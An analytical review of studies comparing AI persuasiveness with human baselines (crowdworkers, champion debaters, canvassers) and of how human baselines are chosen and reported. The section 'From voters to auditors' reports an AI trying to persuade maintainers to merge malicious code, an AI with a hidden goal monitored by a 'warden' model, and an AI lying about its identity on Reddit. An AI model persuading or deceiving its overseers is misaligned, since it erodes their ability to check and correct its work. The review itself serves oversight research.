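Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. It allows comparison of results measured on different scales. In the quiz, compliance differed by 7.6 points and the standard deviation was about 20, which gives a g of about 0.38. A g of 0.02 on the same quiz would be a difference of 0.4 points.

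The 12 results vary widely around their average, and about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. To explain these differences, Hölbling and colleagues recorded features such as the AI model, the subject, the length of the messages, whether the AI could converse, and where the participants came from, but they did not record who the human persuaders were.

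The human persuaders in the seven studies had little in common. In the quiz, they were crowdworkers competing for a prize. Liu and colleagues describe another study as testing GPT-3 against vaccination messages from a public health authority, and according to Anthropic, a third used existing propaganda written by people. An AI might beat the crowdworkers and lose to the propaganda, and the average difference would then be near zero even though AI and people weren't equally persuasive in either study.

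Model, subject and format together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may be overfitting, since they had only 12 results. With so few studies, effects attributed to these features can also come from differences in the human comparison group, which was not one of the features analyzed. All the results for Claude came from two studies, so its lower score in the combined analysis may partly reflect the human material it was compared with in those two.

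The search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models may do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Advertisements are a useful baseline for deciding how to spend a campaign's money, but this comparison doesn't measure how persuasive a person would be in conversation.

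### Sounding persuasive and refusing to concede

The result can also depend on how researchers score the same human baseline. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 13 computer science undergraduates and nine AI set-ups debate British policy on healthcare, immigration and welfare. The students earned £18.60 an hour and argued for the political side the researchers assigned them. Some said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left and right.

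Prolific workers then compared excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine AI set-ups ranked above all 13 students.

The debates also had a formal winner. Debaters on the researchers' platform, PERSUASIO, could make a claim, ask for reasons, give them, concede a point or withdraw one. They lost if they conceded their opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own. A student ranked first by this measure, and students took five of the top ten places in the published ranking, although the number is given as six in the paper's text. The GPT-4o system that had sounded most persuasive, which used several agents and a database of arguments, ranked 13th.

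Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' rhetorical polish does not reliably come with sound logic. Their formal score is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. Each AI debater decided whether it had conceded, so an overly agreeable model could lose a debate in which it had the better arguments, while a student who never gave way could not lose. The ranking may therefore measure stubbornness as much as logic, and the researchers did not test whether the differences between the two rankings could be due to chance. They suggest that future studies compare these results with a neutral judge's verdicts.

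The crowdworkers' preference for the AI debaters is better supported. It rests on 9,702 judgments, and the ranking was similar among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters. But the people the AI debaters outranked were 13 students from one computer science department, so the result is weak evidence of how they would fare against people who persuade for a living.

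## Persuasion against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Champion debaters and professional canvassers are a harder test of an AI's persuasiveness than crowdworkers and students. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against both ordinary people and experts. Three of their four experiments used much the same measure, topics and audience but different human persuaders, so the results show how much the choice of baseline matters. The AI beat every group, but its lead over ordinary people was almost twice its lead over champion debaters.

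### Fourteen minutes to change a stranger's mind

In these three experiments, Prolific workers discussed a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, in a text chat with a human or AI persuader. They rated their agreement on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

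A persuader's effect is how much further people shift towards the proposal than the control group does. If agreement rises from 50 to 60 after a persuasive chat and from 50 to 51 after a neutral one, the effect is 9 points. The AI's lead over a human group is the difference between their effects.

The researchers paid the persuadees about £12 an hour and did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, though not all took part in every experiment. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people with facts and information, which had worked best in earlier research.

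The human persuaders differed in selection, preparation and practice. Random laypeople came from Prolific. Selected laypeople had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, where they got practice but learned only whether they had advanced. The elite debaters had competed at world championships. Each had about five practice chats, totaling an hour and a half, and they also weren't told how persuasive they had been. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

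For the second experiment, the debaters received a coaching tool. It let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments.

The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They saw the issues a week ahead. They earned £140 an hour, about 14 times what Liu and colleagues paid their crowdworkers, and could also win prizes.

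| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 4.1 |
| Coached elite debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The AI's lead was 2.6 points smaller over the winners of an online tournament than over random laypeople. It shrank by one more point against world-class debaters, and by another half a point when those debaters were coached. A researcher who had tested only random laypeople would have been right that the AI was ahead, but would have reported twice the lead it had over coached debaters.

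Surprisingly, despite their experience of 10,000 conversations, the canvassers trailed the AI by about as much as the tournament winners did. They moved people by 6.9 points, compared with about 12.8 for the AI. But canvassers and debaters normally speak aloud, so both groups were less familiar with typed conversation, which is how chatbots usually interact with people.

More people dropped out of chats with human partners than with the AI in the first two experiments, which could have distorted the comparison. The AI was still more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for this.

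They also estimated an effect for each individual persuader, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI's. This is more direct evidence than the group averages for the claim that AI out-persuades any unaided human, but it doesn't rule out an exception. The study aimed for about 1,000 chats per human group, or roughly 15 per estimate. Its main statistical model pulls the estimates for people with few chats towards the average, which guards against lucky scores but can underestimate an unusually good persuader. A stricter test would give the ten best people several hundred chats each.

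### Is it fair to slow the AI down?

The coached debaters tied with the AI only after the researchers limited its speed and the length of its messages. They set targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, based on the debaters' averages in the first experiment. The AI lost about four points under these limits, roughly eight times what the debaters seem to have gained from coaching.

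The limited AI also made about 12 factual claims per chat instead of 37. The people it tried to persuade rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood also fell, but only by about half as much, and they found the AI more humanlike. When the researchers adjusted for the number of checkable claims in each chat, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer significant.

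This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information. The evidence is not conclusive, because the limits also changed the pace of the chat, and a persuader who makes more claims may differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues, whose models beat campaign advertisements, also report results that conflict with earlier findings that telling a model to supply information makes it more persuasive.

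Whether the limits are fair depends on the claim. Anyone using AI to persuade people online will let it write as fast as it can, so a claim about who would win a typed conversation should be tested with the unlimited AI. The tie is better evidence about argument quality, because the AI did no better than a coached debater when it had about as many words and as much time. Reporting only the tie would understate what the AI can do, but reporting only the unlimited result could suggest that the AI understands people better than experts do, when much of its lead may come from fast typing.

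The unlimited contest also put the human persuaders at an artificial disadvantage. The software blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. The experts had to compose every message on the spot, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge may have slowed them down. A real campaign could raise the number of claims per minute, without making anyone a better persuader, by giving its canvassers paragraphs of checked facts to paste in or having two people handle each chat.

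Speech could narrow the gap as well. Fifty-one words in 92 seconds is about 33 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. An AI on the telephone could not talk much faster than that and still be easy to follow, so it would lose most of its speed advantage. The study tested only text, and it notes that people might be more or less persuasive in speech or face to face.

The study also had no group of human experts with AI help. A canvasser who could choose among an AI's drafts might beat both the unaided canvassers and the AI, or might only slow the AI down. The results therefore support a claim about unaided experts in typed conversations, but don't show how experts with AI help would perform.

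### Pennies for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each persuadee chose to give to Save the Children after the chat. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations, according to the latest version of the paper. In the first version, the ratio was nearly three, with the canvassers raising the average gift by 6.4 pence over the control group and the AI raising it by 17.2 pence.

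This was the canvassers' own cause, which makes them a strong baseline. But the donors they had recruited in their normal work gave about £36.50 on average, and a few pence from a bonus someone has just received is a much smaller request. The experiment shows that the AI could change behavior as well as stated opinions, at least when little was at stake.

In September 2026, about five to ten months after most of the chats, the researchers invited all the persuadees back. The changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader had been a person or an AI. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and the earlier chat no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

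### Earlier systems against experts

AI did not always beat experts at persuasion. In 2012, IBM began work on Project Debater, a system that assembled speeches from about 400 million newspaper articles. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world championships, on whether to subsidize preschool. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

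Natarajan won, but the scoring made the debate a poor test of persuasiveness. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) explain in *An autonomous debating system* that 79% of the audience already supported subsidies, Project Debater's side, and only 13% opposed them. Project Debater could therefore win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. If each had persuaded the same share of the people they could win over, Natarajan would have gained about four times as many votes.

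Slonim and colleagues had crowdworkers rate opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing who or what had written them. Project Debater scored well above the other automatic systems and close to, but significantly below, the expert debaters. The team concluded that people still prevailed in debate.

By late 2023, GPT-4 could match professional political consultants at writing short messages. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, asked eight consultants to write messages of under 200 words for and against three propositions: that US elections are rigged, that deportations are a good response to illegal immigration, and that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. The consultants wrote 18 messages. Nearly 5,000 Americans then read messages by either a consultant or GPT-4, except for a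 control group, which read none.

Across all the issues, GPT-4's messages moved readers about two to three points further than the consultants' did. But all eight consultants were Democrats. GPT-4 led by an average of 4.6 points on the three positions associated with the political right, but by only 0.8 points on the three associated with the left, where none of the differences was significant.

The consultants may have been worse at arguing for views they did not hold. The researchers struggled to recruit conservatives, and they acknowledge that Republican consultants might have done better on conservative positions. They found no sign that the Democratic consultants wrote shorter messages for those positions. But even on their own side's positions, the consultants only matched GPT-4.

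Consultants may also do better in their normal working conditions. They often work in groups and can spend weeks on a campaign's wording. Many are also more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of this length. The test was fair in that GPT-4 received the same basic request as the consultants, but it left out much of what campaigns pay consultants to do.

A longer contest produced a near tie. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Five people who did not know the debaters' identities judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time, which is what 256 out of 500 individual verdicts would give. With that many verdicts, the margin of error is at least four points either way, so neither side had a clear lead.

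The model ranked sixth out of 21 on average score, below five of the human debaters and above the other 15. The exact ranking could easily change if they debated again, because 100 debates among 20 people is an average of only five each. The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but no higher on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

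The judges chose a winner and scored the quality of the debate. Debating well is a different skill from changing opinions, but the judges' own views tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether human or model, so their verdicts and their changes in opinion are related.

These studies differ too much to show how fast AI has improved. One compared speeches, another single messages and the third whole debates, and only the consultants were professional persuaders. Still, they make the later result against world-class debaters and canvassers more believable, because weaker models had already matched less accomplished experts.

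### Why the elections looked normal

If AI is more persuasive than professionals, we might expect to see it changing elections. Two critics argue that this has not happened.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, accepts that AI beats experts in experiments but considers the settings contrived. Linch puts AI's persuasiveness outside the lab between that of a median person and a median professional, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of large real-world effects than to the experiments.

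Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviews the evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT have also attracted little attention, and none of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

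According to Tadepalli, the experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Their participants probably don't feel strongly about the issue and have agreed to pay attention, whereas a voter can delete the message.

Some of this evidence has little bearing on conversational AI because it concerns advertisements made with AI, and the experiments did not test whether AI makes better advertisements. Poll errors have many causes, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

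The chatbot figures are more relevant, but they are consistent with the laboratory results. If everyone who replied had shifted by 12.8 points, the AI's effect in the canvasser experiment, a response rate of 1.7% would mean an average shift of about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale among all targeted voters. That is too small to detect with a polling error of four points. There is also no human baseline. To know whether the chatbot did badly, we would need the response rate for human volunteers who texted similar voters.

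The r/ChangeMyView experiment is a partial counterexample, because the AI was more persuasive than ordinary users in a real online forum. Linch considers it more realistic than most studies, partly because the AI lied about its identity, as a malicious AI might. But the posters had asked for arguments, so the result fits the view that AI is very persuasive once people are listening.

Campaigns have to pay to get people to listen, whether an AI or a human does the persuading. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would save a campaign between a quarter and a half of its costs, which is useful but a much smaller advantage than the laboratory results might suggest.

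Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree about reach. They note that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that it is hard to hold people's attention for 14 minutes without paying them. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, attracting attention and inventing ideologies. An AI could be better than a canvasser in a typed conversation and still be worse than a good politician at most of these.

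The critics' main objection is that attention is the biggest obstacle to AI persuasion, since a voter can ignore a chatbot. This objection has much less force when the person being persuaded is an overseer, who has to read what the AI writes to check its work.

### From voters to auditors

In these experiments, the people being persuaded correspond to overseers, since both have to decide whether to accept what an AI tells them. The debaters and canvassers were experts, but the people they tried to persuade were members of the public. A study can therefore compare AI with very strong human persuaders and still provide little evidence about trained overseers.

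The task also differed from an auditor's. Nobody can look up whether Britain should keep its monarchy, so the researchers could not calculate a false approval rate. An auditor usually has records to check and may have a colleague to ask. Auditors are also held accountable for their mistakes, while the people being persuaded had no reason to resist a weak argument.

Persuadees' knowledge seemed to reduce the AI's lead over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points among less-informed people to 5.4 points among better-informed ones. The smaller lead does not prove that informed people resisted the AI better, because the human persuaders may have been more effective with them. Well-informed members of the public are also still far from being specialists.

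MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the model responded to these checks with persuasive tactics, including large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested.

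This looks much like the volume of claims that gave AI its lead over the debaters. But logging a model's tactics does not measure how often they lead people to accept a wrong answer. To show whether GPT-4 was unusually hard to resist, the study would also have needed a comparison with a human adviser defending the same recommendations.

Roush and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, found that expert debate coaches preferred cases written by their AI system, DeepDebater, to those written by people. The coaches were assessing how well the cases would work in a competition, so they could prefer a case without believing it, just as an auditor might find an explanation well written and still reject it.

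AI systems have already tried to persuade real overseers. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, point to an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people on an open-source project to accept malicious code. A project maintainer can read the code, run it and wait a week before deciding whether to merge it. Someone in a 14-minute policy chat has no comparable way to test a political argument, and much less time to consider it. Levy and colleagues write that researchers have not yet systematically studied persuasion as a threat to human control, and call for evaluations of it.

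The result can also depend on who is being persuaded. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), spending about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model being trained made people less susceptible to persuasive AI, though they did not simply reject whatever an AI told them. The study also suggests that tests in which one AI tries to persuade another may overestimate how easily people are persuaded.

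Overseers could also have help from an AI. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a second model, the warden, that monitors a conversation between a user and an AI that may have a hidden goal, such as gaining access to the user's files. The warden sees everything except the models' private reasoning. The user then has help in resisting persuasion, but must judge when to trust the warden.

The length limits that let debaters tie with the AI suggest a simpler safeguard. A company can limit how much its own AI system writes in a request for approval, though it can't do the same to an outside persuader. If checking a claim takes two minutes, an overseer needs 74 minutes to check 37 claims and 24 to check 12. Shorter explanations might leave out important details, so the company would have to test whether they reduce false approvals.

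None of these studies had AI and human experts try to persuade the same trained overseers of something false. Researchers could do this by giving experienced programmers a set of code changes, some with planted bugs, and having either an AI or a skilled human colleague argue for accepting each one. Some programmers would decide from the conversation alone, while others could run the code and consult a second reviewer. Comparing how often the AI and the human colleagues won approval for buggy changes would show whether the AI's advantage over champion debaters holds with people who know the subject and can check what it tells them.

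## How comparison groups are chosen and reported

Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing a human comparison group, which can range from random laypeople to champion debaters. Some propose a cross-section of the population, others count only the best result an expert can produce, and still others would test people and AI as a team.

### A cross-section of adults or the best expert attempt

Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI with people in general on ten broad abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test only adults with an upper secondary education because many real-world tasks need knowledge that people acquire by adulthood, usually with the help of schooling. An AI's score on each ability would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would match almost anyone in the sample.

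A percentile is easy to interpret, but a random sample will include few people with rare skills. If one adult in 500 can do a task well, a sample of 200 has a 67% chance of including none of them (0.998 to the 200th power). An AI could then beat everyone in the sample and still be worse than every specialist. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They mention a stricter test, requiring the AI to match the sample's highest score, but note that the uncertainty of a highest score is hard to estimate.

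*TasteVal* uses the highest expert score on each task. Its experts, about three per task, had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Using the best score raises the human baseline even if the experts are no more skilled. Suppose an expert's attempt is equally likely to score 40 or 80 points, for an average of 60. Two independent attempts both score 40 a quarter of the time, so the better of the two averages 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40, or 70 points. With three attempts, the average best score rises to 75. An AI that averages 65 would score five points above the average expert but five points below the average for the better of two.

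*TasteVal* gave the AI models no such advantage, because it averaged their scores over six runs per task. If the AI in the example scored 50 on half of its runs and 80 on the other half, the better of two runs would average 72.5, which would put the AI ahead again. Anyone who uses the best human attempt should therefore also report the AI's best result from the same number of attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts despite this handicap. *TasteVal* measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing time, so a score of 2 means reaching the expert's result in half the computing time. Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead looks much smaller if computing time is ignored. Its final solutions improved on a deliberately weak starting solution by 14% more than the experts' did.

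The confidence interval covers variation between tasks and between AI runs, but not variation in which experts took part, because it treats the experts' best results as fixed. Burnell and colleagues were worried about this same uncertainty. With about three people per task, adding one exceptional expert could have noticeably raised the best human result.

The budgets were also equal in computing time but not in money. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, mostly for salary, while an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. A company could buy 32 AI runs for the price of one expert run and keep the best, so the comparison may understate what AI can do for the same money.

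### Dating when AI passed each group

Researchers have also tried to put many kinds of people on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the capability of AI models and the difficulty of tests together, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the scale by treating each group as if it were an AI model.

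| Group | Who they were | Capability score | When leading AI models passed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average humans | Crowdworkers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | PhD-level specialists and professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | Experts' pooled results | 2.97 | No date given |
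| Top performers | Elite individuals | 4.53 | Forecast: October 2027 |

The forecast dates come from a straight line fitted to the scores of the leading models, and they apply only to technical and scientific tests. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the forecast is already outdated.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab warns that most groups have only two to four scores. The scores also come from different studies, with different sample sizes, incentives, time limits and tools. The top performers' level is based on two people, the top player on a test called GeoBench and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who each scored 90% on different tests. The forecast's 95% interval, from May 2027 to March 2028, does not account for uncertainty about that level.

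Even the word "expert" covers different groups. On GPQA Diamond, one group of specialists who had or were pursuing PhDs scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. An AI that scored 75% would outperform the second group but not the first. Skilled generalists scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the set favors questions that mislead non-experts.

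The committee scores are also hard to interpret because they measure different things on different tests. On a finance test, the committee's score is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. On FrontierMath, it is the share of problems that several teams solved between them in four and a half hours. Neither score is based on a majority vote, which the word "committee" might suggest.

The ranking of the human groups also depends on which tests the researchers include. They left out eight of the 38 tests that people find easy but AI models have done badly on, such as visual puzzles and common-sense questions. When they put those eight back, average humans ranked as more capable than domain experts. Crowdworkers had taken many of the easy tests, where a high score counts for a lot because AI models did badly, while the experts had mostly taken hard exams. Testing every group on the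 same range of tasks would fix this, but few studies give experts easy questions or crowdworkers hard ones.

### What studies should disclose about the people

Readers can allow for an unusual comparison group only if the study describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for the documents that AI companies publish about new models. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its rules for human baselines would suit almost any subject.

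At a minimum, a report must give the number of participants and their qualifications. If it calls them experts, it must name their field and their education or experience. To earn full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators recruited them and disclose likely sources of bias, such as taking every expert from one research group. Under the standard, evaluators should also report statistics on human performance, any differences between the human test and the AI test, and how they got people to perform at their best. A company that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

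For the AI's own results, McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the highest score to be the most useful figures in most cases. The average shows what a model usually does, while the highest score shows the most dangerous thing it did. They also require a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. These details let a reader tell when a company has compared an AI's best run with an average person.

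*TasteVal* shows why differences in test conditions matter. In a variant of four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0, and its score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see the scoring method, so the researchers treat 0.54 as a lower bound. Without that context, the figure might suggest that the experts were nearly twice as efficient. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

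Practice may also affect the comparison. The experts had to describe each experiment in writing, and an AI monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague or too detailed. It rejected five to six per run from the best experts and about one every two runs from Opus 5.5. Across all the experts, the rejection rate was 69% lower at the end of a run than at the beginning, so they were evidently still learning the system. Rejections used no computing time, and the researchers don't consider them clear evidence that the experts underperformed. Giving the experts a practice task first would have helped settle whether inexperience with the system hurt their results.

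McCaslin and colleagues' standard measures disclosure, not the quality of the test. A company could in principle earn full credit for a baseline of three undergraduates if it described them properly. That disclosure would still help readers, because they could see how weak the comparison was.

Published studies often leave out many details about their human evaluations. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by AI. They looked for 20 details about the human evaluation and expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of them, but the median paper reported seven.

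| Detail | Papers that left it out |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 15% |
| Number of people judging | 23% |
| Any demographic information | 29% |
| Instructions to the judges | About half |
| Where the researchers recruited them | 65% |
| Payment | 71% |
| Statistical measures | 91% |

None of the papers used a power analysis, which estimates how many observations a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Among those that reported the number of judges, the median was three. Half of the papers with demographic information described their judges as domain experts, and 13% used their own authors.

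Actual reporting is probably worse, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however vague. Mistakes are also easy to make. Their own paper gives its coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in one place and 73% in another.

These papers asked people to rate text, and many did not compare people with AI, so the percentages may not hold for studies of oversight. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) examined 115 human baselines and also found shortcomings in how researchers had built them. Missing details about pay, recruitment or instructions are especially damaging in comparisons with AI, because readers need those details to judge whether a different group would have beaten the AI.

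### Should teams be the standard comparison?

Even a well-described baseline of people working alone is little evidence of how they would do with AI. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should more often use "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They believe that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people, and that team tests can directly measure qualities such as whether a person can understand the AI's output.

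*AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes a team's performance as *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the AI's computing budget and *L* is minutes of human time. Researchers would measure the person alone as *f*(0, *L*), the AI alone as *f*(*K*, 0), and the two together. They would also measure how much each extra minute of human time adds to performance.

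Suppose an auditor finds 50 of 100 planted errors in an hour, an AI finds 60, and the two together find 70. The AI raises the auditor's total by 20, and the auditor raises the AI's by 10. If the team finds 80 errors when given a second hour, the auditor was short of time, and the company can pay for longer checks. If it finds only 71, more time barely helps, and the auditor probably needs better tools or more knowledge. A single score for the auditor could not distinguish between these explanations.

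Kulveit and colleagues add that improving an AI's solo performance can make a team worse. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that people struggle to predict when a highly accurate but complex model will fail. To assess oversight, Kulveit and colleagues would measure how many errors the human supervisor detects and how well the supervisor stays attentive.

One proposal is to start with real software problems and four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a human-AI team working together live, and a human-AI team taking turns. The researchers would record how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. That would come much closer to measuring oversight than counting the problems solved, because people can also solve more problems by deferring to a good model.

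Cost is the most obvious objection. *TasteVal*'s 24 expert runs cost about $219,000, at $9,123 each, but the researchers could reuse that baseline for all 20 AI models. Testing a new team of the same size for each model would have cost about $4.4 million.

Team results also go out of date whenever a new model appears, because the AI is part of what the researchers measured. On *TasteVal*, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, by the time a six-month team study was run and published, newer models would score four times as high as the one it tested. An unaided human baseline lasts longer, which is one reason McCaslin and colleagues favor human comparisons over comparisons with other recent models. But human baselines are not always fully unaided. *TasteVal*'s experts relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to write their code, and a better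 coding model might have changed their results.

Kulveit and colleagues propose reducing the cost by testing most models alone, using AI stand-ins for people during development, and saving real participants for systems close to release. They concede that the stand-ins probably underrepresent human biases and fatigue. This is a serious weakness for oversight research, which needs to study tired reviewers who trust the AI too much. In the debate experiments, AI judges also often reacted differently from people to the same arguments, which is another reason for caution.

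Scores for the person, the AI and the team also may not show how much each contributed. In the team that found 70 errors, the auditor might have accepted all 60 of the AI's findings and added 10, or wrongly dismissed five and added 15. All three scores would be the same in both cases. But the first auditor may be deferring to the AI, while the second checks its findings and makes mistakes, so the two need different training.

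People also differ in how well they work with AI, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a particularly important confounder. A team of experienced users might beat a team of beginners even if both had the same AI and subject knowledge. Researchers would therefore need to measure this skill separately, or at least report how much practice participants had.

Recording each session would help with both problems, because researchers could see which errors each side found and which correct findings the person rejected. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats such transcripts as an optional part of a centaur evaluation, but studies of oversight should require them. Even a full transcript cannot show whether someone who approved an answer had checked it, so researchers would still need to plant errors and report the false approval rate.
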